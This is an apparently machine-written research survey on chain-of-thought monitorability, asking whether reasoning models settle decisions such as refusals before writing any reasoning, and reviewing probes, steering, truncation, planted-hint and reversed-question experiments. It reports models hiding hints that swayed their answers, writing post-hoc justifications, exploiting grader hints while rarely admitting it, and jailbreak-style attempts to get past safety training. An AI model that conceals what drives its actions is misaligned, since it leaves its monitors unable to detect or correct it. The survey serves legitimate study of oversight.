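# Chain-of-thought monitorability when key decisions are made before any reasoning is written

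## Visible reasoning, monitors and what it means to decide first

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train models to do this because it improves performance on difficult problems. A person or another model can also read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. This monitoring assumes that the text shows something about how the model came to act as it did. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 complicate that assumption, because researchers can often predict what a reasoning model will do from its internal state before it has written any reasoning.

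Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, reproduce a typical exchange with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model whose internals anyone can download and inspect. The user asks for a list of the equipment needed to set up a fentanyl laboratory, with advice on buying it in Mexico in a way that is hard to trace. The model first processes the prompt, before the user sees any output. It then writes its reasoning, in which it identifies the request as one for help with a drug laboratory, matches it to a policy on illicit behaviour and finally notes that it must refuse. Its final response is a one-sentence apology.

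An ordinary chat model begins its reply at once, so it can only decide whether to refuse at the boundary between the prompt and the reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues list three points where a reasoning model might decide, namely the boundary between prompt and reasoning, somewhere during the reasoning, and the boundary between reasoning and final response. The last looks unlikely in the fentanyl case, since the reasoning already ends in a refusal. But the printed text doesn't show which of the first two occurred. The model could have written the same sentences while working out that the request breaks a policy, or while justifying a refusal it had already decided on.

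### Why the order matters to a monitor

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a model's reasoning, actions or internal states to detect misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought together with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions, which the developer can then block, replace with a safer action or examine more closely. The paper's case for this method rests partly on the claim that hard tasks force models to think in writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

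Suppose an agent with access to a company's bank account writes out reasoning that explains why a certain transfer is appropriate. If the agent weighed the decision in that text, a monitor can read the considerations that led to the transfer and has a fair chance of spotting a bad one. If the agent had already decided before the text began, the text may be post-hoc reasoning, which is reasoning written after its conclusion has been fixed. The actual cause of the decision, such as an instruction planted in an email, might then not appear anywhere in the text. The monitor could still see that a transfer was coming and stop it, but it would have trouble telling why the agent chose to make it.

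An early decision is not necessarily a fault. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) train classifiers to predict refusals, and they point out that some prompts are so unambiguous that the right choice is trivial. The fentanyl request is surely one of these. They are concerned with the general case, where the reasoning should be able to change the outcome.

### What the model has computed before it writes

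A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector for that token, called the hidden state or activation. This vector contains 2,560 numbers in Qwen3.5-4B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examine in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. A token's hidden state can depend on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's state into a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. It produces its reasoning and its final response in the same way.

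Unlike generated text, the whole prompt exists before the model starts, so the model can process its tokens in parallel, in a single pass through the layers. The last token of the prompt is the first position from which the whole request is visible, and the hidden state there must hold whatever the model needs to choose the first word of its reasoning. The model has therefore done a good deal of computation before it writes any reasoning.

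*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an upper bound on how much serial computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. The bound is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that the architecture permits. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the chain has at most 11,662 steps at the maximum input length, and vast numbers of other operations can run in parallel. A trained model may use much less, but the bound leaves a lot of room for answering a question like "is this a request for help with a drug laboratory?".

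Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. To return a result from the top layer to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it in again. A computation that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows therefore has to go through the text. A long proof may need many written steps, but a yes-or-no choice about a familiar kind of request may need none, so the architecture alone does not guarantee that the model will make such a choice in writing.

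Researchers differ slightly in where they take the early reading. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) use the state just before the first reasoning token in *Therefore I am. I Think*, which examines whether models decide to call a tool before they reason about it. Ri and colleagues use the state at the first reasoning token, when one token has already been written.

### Readable, fixed, causal

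Being able to predict a refusal from the model's early state does not by itself show that the model had already decided to refuse. Three separate claims are involved, and each needs a different kind of test: that the outcome can be read from the early state, that it is fixed by then, and that the early state causes it.

The instrument for readability is the probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts something about the model's behaviour. To build one, researchers run the model on many prompts, save the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen layer and token, and label each case by what the model finally did. They then fit a set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ so that

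$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

comes out near 1 for, say, refusals and near 0 for compliance. What counts is how the probe does on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For example, a probe might score five requests, three of which the model went on to refuse. The refused requests get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the answered ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The refused request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one refused and one answered request (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

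A probe can have a high AUROC even when the model's decisions are far from fixed. Suppose a model refuses half the requests in a test set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that only tells the two halves apart has an AUROC of 0.90, yet no request has a fixed outcome, since one run in ten goes the other way. A probe may also succeed just by picking up what kind of request it is, much as anybody who reads the fentanyl request can predict a refusal without looking inside the model.

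Whether the outcome is fixed depends on what would happen on other runs. Each token is drawn at random, so the same prompt leads to different reasoning across runs, and sometimes to a different result. To resample, a researcher fixes the prompt and perhaps some of the reasoning, has the model generate the rest many times, and counts the outcomes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to support claims about what caused an answer, and that researchers have to look at the distribution of chains the model could have written.

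Yamaguchi and colleagues resample at two levels, drawing several chains of thought for each prompt and several final responses for each chain. Suppose the model always refuses after one chain and always complies after another. The responses then vary between the chains but not within either, so the prompt had not fixed the outcome, which depended on which chain the model wrote.

Yamaguchi and colleagues note that consistent outcomes across runs do not prove that a model decided early. A model may refuse on every run and still reach the refusal through its reasoning each time, just as someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper gets the same product every time but needs the paper. To test for an early decision in the strict sense, meaning an outcome fixed before the first token of reasoning, researchers can cut the reasoning short or replace part of it and see whether the outcome changes.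 A handwritten replacement may be so unlike anything the model would produce that its effect reveals little about ordinary reasoning, which is why Macar and colleagues prefer replacements sampled from the model itself.

To find out whether the early state causes the outcome, researchers have to change the state. In steering they add a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues construct theirs from two averages: $\boldsymbol{\mu}_+$, the mean hidden state over prompts where the model went on to call a tool, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_-$, the mean over prompts where it did not. The steered state is

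$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-),$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction. If the model now calls a tool where it previously did not, and an unrelated vector of similar size has no such effect, then the direction has some influence on the choice.

Esakkiraja and colleagues compute the vector from the model's state before any reasoning, but they add it both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes. A changed outcome could therefore come from altering the early state or from continuing to add the vector during the reasoning that follows. Isolating the effect of the early state would require intervening only there.

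A signal can also cause an outcome without fixing it. A push that raises the chance of refusal from 50 to 70 per cent is a real cause, but the model may still comply. Conversely, an outcome may be fixed even though the signal that the probe found has no causal effect. Every later token can still draw on the request, so the model could arrive at the refusal from the prompt alone, whatever was readable at the boundary. The general point is old in research on probes. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats what follows from a successful probe as much less obvious than the success itself, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care about what the mere presence of information in a network can prove.

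*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of written arithmetic, makes the same caution slightly more precise. An answer that a probe can extract early may differ from the one the model would give if stopped and asked at that moment, and the model's preference at that moment may change as it continues computing. Han and colleagues add that a probe for the final answer may be detecting the word the model is about to write.

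### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the output. Monitorability is how well a monitor can use what it is shown to infer a given property of the model's behaviour. Researchers have often used evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define both terms more strictly. They call a reasoning step faithful when the model's hidden states encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. Faithfulness is therefore a relation between the text and the computation, regardless of who reads the text. They call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors when a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline on held-out test cases. The same chain of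 thought can therefore be monitorable for an expert but not for a small language model.

Faithfulness and monitorability do not always occur together. Suppose that GPT-OSS-20B had settled on refusing before it wrote anything about fentanyl. Its reasoning would then be a doubtful account of how the refusal came about, but a monitor could still use it to predict the refusal. Conversely, a model might give its true grounds for calling a piece of code safe in terms that the monitor cannot follow or check. Whether the reasoning influences behavior is a separate question. Macar and colleagues observe that written reasoning can affect what a model does without being a straightforward explanation of its internal processes.

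Researchers also measure faithfulness and monitorability differently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by giving a predictor the model's reasoning and answer on one question, then having it predict the model's answer to a similar, altered question. If the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer, it should help the predictor. The paper tests monitorability by introducing an influence that changes the model's answer and having a monitor try to detect that influence from the chain of thought alone.

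Any result of this kind also depends on what the monitor can see. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the internal computation, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For instance, a summary may omit hedging and backtracking that a monitor could have used to judge how firmly the model held its conclusion. Probes work on the internal computation, which outside researchers can access only in open-weight models.

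## Tests that use only the written reasoning

Before reasoning models existed, researchers changed prompts or written reasoning to see how the answers changed, and the results led them to suspect that models justify answers they have already chosen. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman put a bias in the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Some prompts contained solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct one always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when it led a model to a wrong option, the model argued for that option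 in detail.

The explanations therefore left out a cause of the answer. They may still have helped produce it, since a bias can influence an argument sentence by sentence, and the argument can then lead to the answer. Researchers have to alter the text to find out whether it affects the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They drew 100 chains of thought per question and split each one into sentences, with an average of four per chain.

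One question comes from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. It states that 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and it asks what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model's reasoning has four sentences. The first two restate the figures, the third multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and the fourth names option D. To run the truncation test, the researchers keep none of these sentences, then the first, then the first two, and so on. Each time they ask the model for the single most likely answer and note whether it matches the answer after the full chain. Two imaginary models might respond like this (option B is 24%):

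| Reasoning kept | Model that needs the text | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | D |
| 1 sentence | B | D |
| 2 sentences | B | D |
| 3 sentences | D | D |
| All 4 sentences | D | D |

Lanham and colleagues plot the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning kept, and use the area above the curve as a score. If straight lines connect the points, the first model here scores 0.625 and the second scores 0. A low score suggests post-hoc reasoning, because the later sentences did not change the answer.

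The real model scored 0.44 on AQuA, where the reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time, but only 0.02 on ARC Easy, which consists of grade-school science questions. The gap is not very surprising, since without any reasoning the model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right, compared with 28% on AQuA. But the score doesn't depend only on how much the reasoning improves accuracy, because reasoning can evidently change answers without improving them. LogiQA, which consists of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, had the second-highest score (0.26), although reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

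In a second test, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In the television question, they changed 24% to 20%. The model went on to calculate 6%, found no such option, and chose the nearest one, 4.67%, so it was clearly using the text. This test ranked the eight tasks in nearly the same order as truncation did. However, it can't distinguish a model that notices the error and recovers from one that ignores its reasoning, because both get the same score.

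They also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when allowed to reason. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier, probably because a more capable model can do more of the work without writing. But a model that guesses will also change its answer often, which makes it look as if it depends on its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), a replication of the size experiments, corrects for this by measuring how often answers change when only the order of the options is changed.

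Lanham and colleagues warn that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might work out 24% of 30% while it processes the prompt and then write down the same multiplication. The text would not influence the answer, but it would correctly describe how the model reached it. Reasoning that does change the answer may still leave out something important. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that influence on the answer and faithfulness are separate properties. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial beliefs were strong, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely when those beliefs were weak.

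### Truncation in newer models

The chains in Lanham's experiments were a few sentences long, but reasoning models write far more. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied truncation to three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems. After every sentence, they made the model answer and recorded its confidence in that answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

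Scalena and colleagues call that sentence the commitment boundary. In Gemma 4 it came after only 13–23% of the reasoning, and in GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. The models often hedged and rechecked afterward, but this had little effect. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, 95% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered a fifth of the numbers there, 61% of the answers stayed the same.

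These figures don't measure decisions made before the first word, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Those are the cases where an early decision is most plausible. In the chains that remained, Scalena and colleagues found that a model can need the first part of its reasoning and gain little from the rest.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a similar surplus in five reasoning models, which wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after their trial answer first matched the final one. This measure can somewhat overstate the surplus, because the first match may be a lucky guess that the model drops and later returns to.

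How much a model depends on its written reasoning also varies with the model and its training. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step at a time in the reasoning of three ordinary chat and coding models, cut off everything after it, and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. On arithmetic word problems, corruption removed nearly all of that preference in Llama and DeepSeek. On a set of logic puzzles that Gemma solved 99% of the time, corruption increased Gemma's preference for the right answer by about half, so something other than the written steps must have been producing those answers.

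In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that on commonsense and analytical questions, models trained on the output of other reasoning models relied heavily on their own written reasoning. Other reasoning models and ordinary chat models often used theirs to justify answers they had already reached. Boppana and colleagues (2026), who likewise make models answer before they finish reasoning, found that this reliance also depends on how difficult the question is.

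### Hints that go unmentioned

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the planted-bias test to reasoning models. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their acknowledgment rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

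Young repeated the design on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. An answer counted as influenced if it changed to that option, which happened 10,276 times. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It did so in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint made a large difference:

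| Hint | What the model reads | Influenced answers that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford expert favours this option | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this option as correct | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

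The sixth hint, which always put the target option first, rarely worked. The order of the table is mildly encouraging for monitoring, because models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that used social pressure least often.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, nearly double the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a looser standard of acknowledgement account for the gap. The standard alone can change the rate considerably. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scores the same 10,276 cases in three ways and finds acknowledgement rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. I would not read much into any single percentage, but omissions were a substantial minority under all three methods.

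A monitor's chance of detecting the hint also depends on whether it reads the chain of thought or only the final response. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final responses.

Some of the hint's apparent influence may be chance, since a model unsure between four options will sometimes pick the hinted one anyway. *CRoS* (2026), which uses the hint test to evaluate a training method, reduces this problem by asking open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they show that other measures of faithfulness often rate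 the same chains as faithful. They also find that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly by changing the reasoning the model writes. In such cases the reasoning omits a cause of the answer, but the model had not necessarily decided before it began to write.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Planted hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unmentioned biases in ordinary factual questions. They gave a range of models 4,834 pairs of reversed comparisons, asking each question in a separate conversation. If the right answer to "Is X bigger than Y?" is yes, the right answer to "Is Y bigger than X?" is no, so a model that argues for the same answer both times is wrong in one of the two conversations.

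Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had to say whether Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, lies south of the Ajay River in India. It does, but the model said no in 126 of 200 responses. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, it correctly said no in 198 of 200. Ignorance of geography can't easily explain this, since the model needs the same two locations for both questions.

One contradiction could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues sampled each question repeatedly. They counted a pair only if accuracy differed significantly between the two versions and the errors matched the model's overall bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The reasoning in these pairs usually looked coherent. Often the model changed a fact to suit its answer, giving the correct value in one version and a wrong one in the other. In other pairs it kept the facts the same but changed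 its argument.

The rates were mostly low. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended reasoning, 0.25% with a budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens, and 0.04% with a budget of about 1,000. The rate was lowest at the 1,000-token budget partly because the model more often declined to give a clear answer.

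An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2–19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. This is more than the share of pairs that the best models failed, so ambiguity could account for some of those models' failures, but it is a much weaker explanation for GPT-4o-mini's.

### Models trained to reason post hoc

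All these tests are hard to check on an ordinary model, because there is no independent record of whether its reasoning was post hoc. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by building models with known faults, which they call model organisms.

The experiment started from OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, and three kinds of puzzle: making a binary string alternate with as few swaps as possible, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. Reasoning normally matters for these tasks. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15–18% of them without reasoning and over 90% with it.

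To make a post-hoc reasoner, Liu and colleagues added the correct answer to each prompt and told the model to write plausible reasoning for it. They then trained the model on 5,000 examples per task, each with a sound chain of thought followed by the answer. A comparison model learned from the same chains, but its prompts did not include the answers. Two other models had different faults. One wrote its reasoning in a code that replaced digits and key terms with other words, and the other wrote about an unrelated puzzle before answering.

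The measure meant to catch post-hoc reasoning is called necessity. It compares the probability of the model's answer after its full reasoning, $p_{\text{orig}}$, with the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason, $p_{\text{nec}}$:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{nec}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{nec}})}.$$

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with reasoning and 0.01 without, the score is about 0.96. If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is 0. The score can be high even when the model is nearly certain of the answer with or without reasoning, because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities' logarithms. For example, probabilities of 0.99 with reasoning and 0.90 without give a score of 0.83.

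On all three puzzles, the post-hoc model's necessity score fell further below its starting level as training went on, as Liu and colleagues had predicted. Two other measures detected the other faults. Rewording the reasoning hurt the performance of the model that wrote in code, though this effect tended to fade later in training. Swapping in irrelevant reasoning of the same length made little difference to the model that already wrote about the wrong puzzle.

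This is a fairly easy test for the necessity measure. When the researchers remove the reasoning, the prompt still contains the correct answer, so the model only has to copy it. A model that had settled on an answer without writing it down would be a harder case, which the experiment doesn't include. Liu and colleagues also caution that an instruction not to reason may disrupt some models more than others. A high score might then reflect how a model was trained to respond rather than how much it depends on its reasoning.

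### When the conclusion formed

None of these tests can establish when a model reached its conclusion. The imaginary model answers D however much of the television reasoning the researchers remove. It may have calculated 7.2% while processing the question. But the model also does computation while processing the request for a final answer, so it could have calculated 7.2% only then, and its answers would be the same in both cases.

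Hints raise the same problem. A hint stays in the prompt, so it can affect the model before it writes any reasoning, partway through, or when it picks an option. A leaning towards "no" could likewise settle the answer at the start or influence which facts the model recalls as it writes.

To investigate this, Arcuschin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states at various points in the prompt to predict how often the model would say yes to a given type of question. The best probe explained about 67% of the variation on types of question left out of its training. This figure is probably a little high, because it was the best result from many combinations of layer and position. It still suggests that the model's leaning towards yes or no was present before it started to reason. However, the probe predicted an average over many questions of the same type, so the reasoning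 could still settle the answer to an individual question even if the model generally leaned towards "no".

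## Refusal can be predicted before the first word of reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues trained probes that predicted how a model leans across many questions of one type. Ri and colleagues read a model's hidden state at the first token of its reasoning and try to predict whether it will refuse a single request. Refusal is a good place to look for early decisions because developers have come to rely on reasoning to make models refuse the right things.

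### Thinking as a safeguard

A model that reasons before it answers can, in principle, check a request against its safety rules. This check might reveal that a short story about a chemist is really a request for a recipe, or that an alarming question is harmless. The best-known method based on this idea is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to use its chain of thought to reflect on the request, find the policy passages that apply, and draft a response that follows them.

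GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning about the fentanyl laboratory follows these steps closely, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that OpenAI trained the model with deliberative alignment. But that training may have taught the model only to add a policy review to a refusal it would have given anyway.

Ri and colleagues had some reason to suspect this, because earlier research had found that the safety training of ordinary chat models is rather shallow. Whether such a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply, and attackers can often get past that training by manipulating those tokens. A long chain of thought might or might not fix this weakness.

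### The prompts and the labels

A model can mistakenly answer a harmful request (harmful compliance) or refuse a benign one (over-refusal). It can easily bring the rate of either mistake to zero by refusing everything or answering everything, so reasoning improves its judgement only if it lowers one rate without raising the other.

Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Of their 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 come from WildJailbreak and disguise a harmful request to get it past the model's safety training. The other 500 are expert-written requests from FORTRESS about topics such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. The 2,885 benign prompts resemble harmful ones, for instance because they contain words that can trigger a refusal. For the probes, the researchers increased the number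 of benign prompts to 6,750.

The researchers deliberately avoided sets of harmful requests that a model nearly always refuses, because these would leave a probe almost nothing to predict. GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 4.1% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, but with 44.9% of those in FORTRESS.

Four classifiers then labeled each final response as a refusal or not, without access to the reasoning. For the probes, a response counted as a refusal if at least three of the four labeled it as one.

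### The signal at the first token

Each model produced one completion per prompt. Ri and colleagues took the last-layer hidden state at the first reasoning token, reduced it to the 100 directions in which these states vary most, and fitted a probe to predict the final label. They fitted the probe on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until they had tested every prompt.

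Probes predicted refusal with an AUROC between 0.840 and 0.948 when harmful and benign prompts were scored separately. When all prompts were scored together, the AUROC rose to between 0.897 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.971 for Qwen3-8B. The pooled task is probably easier because a probe can improve its score just by telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

They also report that the probes reached a balanced accuracy of 76.3–87.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliances that a probe identifies correctly. Ordinary accuracy would overstate the probes' performance because Qwen3-8B answered 87% of the harmful prompts. A rule that always predicts compliance would be right 87% of the time on those prompts, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

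The probe might just be detecting which word will come first, if models open differently when they are about to refuse. To check, Ri and colleagues trained a second classifier on the identity of the first token alone. In the pooled test, its AUROC was about 0.50 for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B.

*First Token Matters* (2026) helps explain why the first word is so uninformative. It uses the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a model favours at each layer, to compare harmful requests that a reasoning model eventually refused with ones that it answered. In both groups, the last layers made openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" more likely and words such as "Sorry" less likely. A chat model's refusal often begins with an apology, but a reasoning model seems to begin its thinking in the same agreeable way whether or not it later refuses.

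The first-token control rules out only the simplest explanation, since the probe may still be recognising the type of request rather than a decision.

The result had precedents. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* had used a similar probe on the first token of a model's reply to study when refusal signals emerge. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) had found that a linear probe on the early part of a chain of thought could predict whether the final response would be safe. Hidden states were substantially better predictors than the written reasoning, which often misled even strong text classifiers. Ri and colleagues probe earlier, when the model has written almost no reasoning.

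### Where the signal comes from

The signal could have built up at any point while the model processed the request. To find out where, Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the request to the end of the input. In all four models, the signal was weak at most positions and then jumped near the end.

Some rise is inevitable, because a hidden state early in the request cannot reflect later words. But the late jump looks more like a computation that the model performs once it has the full request and has to begin a response. If the model only accumulated evidence as it read, the climb would probably be steadier.

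They also tracked how far apart the refused and answered requests were at each point in the reasoning. They divided every chain of thought into 100 positions and computed a ratio at each position $t$:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_R(t) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_W(t)}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the average hidden state of chains that end in refusal, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_R$, and the average for chains that end in compliance, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_C$. The denominator is the total variance within the two groups. A high value means the groups are far apart relative to the spread within them.

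In every model the ratio started high, fell during the reasoning and rose again at the end. Nearly every chain is doing the same thing at the first token, but halfway through, one may be discussing chemistry and another copyright law. That variety alone would increase the denominator, so the ratio could fall even if the decision was still represented just as clearly.

An early leaning towards refusal does not always last. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025) used probes at successive points in the reasoning and found that many poorly aligned reasoning models identify a harmful request and keep a strong refusal signal through most of their thinking, but the signal drops sharply in the last tokens before the response. The paper traces the drop mainly to a set of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that suppress refusal. In these cases, predicting refusal from the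 first token would give the wrong answer.

The high AUROC scores are consistent with this kind of reversal. They are also consistent with chance affecting whether the model refuses, since a probe can rank requests well even when no request's outcome is fixed in advance.

### How much the rest of the reasoning changes

To see whether outcomes are fixed early, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight chains of thought per prompt. They cut each chain after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses from every cut. If $q$ is the share of those eight responses that refuse, their measure, called continuation variance, is the average over chains of

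$$4q(1-q).$$

If all eight responses refuse, $q = 8/8$ and the value is 0. If seven refuse and one complies, it is $4 \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{8}$, or about 0.44. An even split gives the maximum of 1. A model with an independent 50% chance of refusing each time would average 0.875, a little below the maximum, because eight responses often split unevenly.

All four models scored below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the reasoning fixed, and the score fell further as the fixed part grew. A model would score roughly 0.2 if about 6% of responses from each cut differed from that cut's usual outcome. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly follows the direction set by its opening.

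Comparison with a fair coin can overstate the evidence for some of these models, though, because a model that rarely refuses would score low even if it refused at random. Qwen3-8B refuses about 9% of the harmful and benign prompts combined. If it refused at that rate regardless of the prompt or the reasoning, it would score only about 0.3. GPT-OSS-20B refuses more than half of the prompts, so it would score about 0.85 if it refused at random. Its low score is therefore much better evidence that something has determined whether it refuses.

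The first fifth of the reasoning, rather than the prompt, could determine whether the model refuses. If half of a prompt's chains always led to refusal and half to compliance, the continuation variance would be 0 even though the prompt did not determine the outcome. This possibility fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that fixing a particular chain of thought substantially reduces the variation in refusals.

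In other experiments in the paper that vary the amount of thinking, Ri and colleagues make the model answer as soon as its shortened reasoning ends. If they do the same here, a low score at 20% shows that the model answers consistently when stopped there, but not that it would give the same answer after finishing its reasoning. For example, a model that always complied when stopped at 20% and always refused after 100% would score 0 at both points.

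Ri and colleagues made a more direct comparison, between no reasoning and full reasoning. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses with thinking turned on and 32 with it turned off, and labelled the prompt by what the majority of responses did in each setting. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70–97% of prompts kept the same label, so thinking reversed the majority outcome for up to 30% of them.

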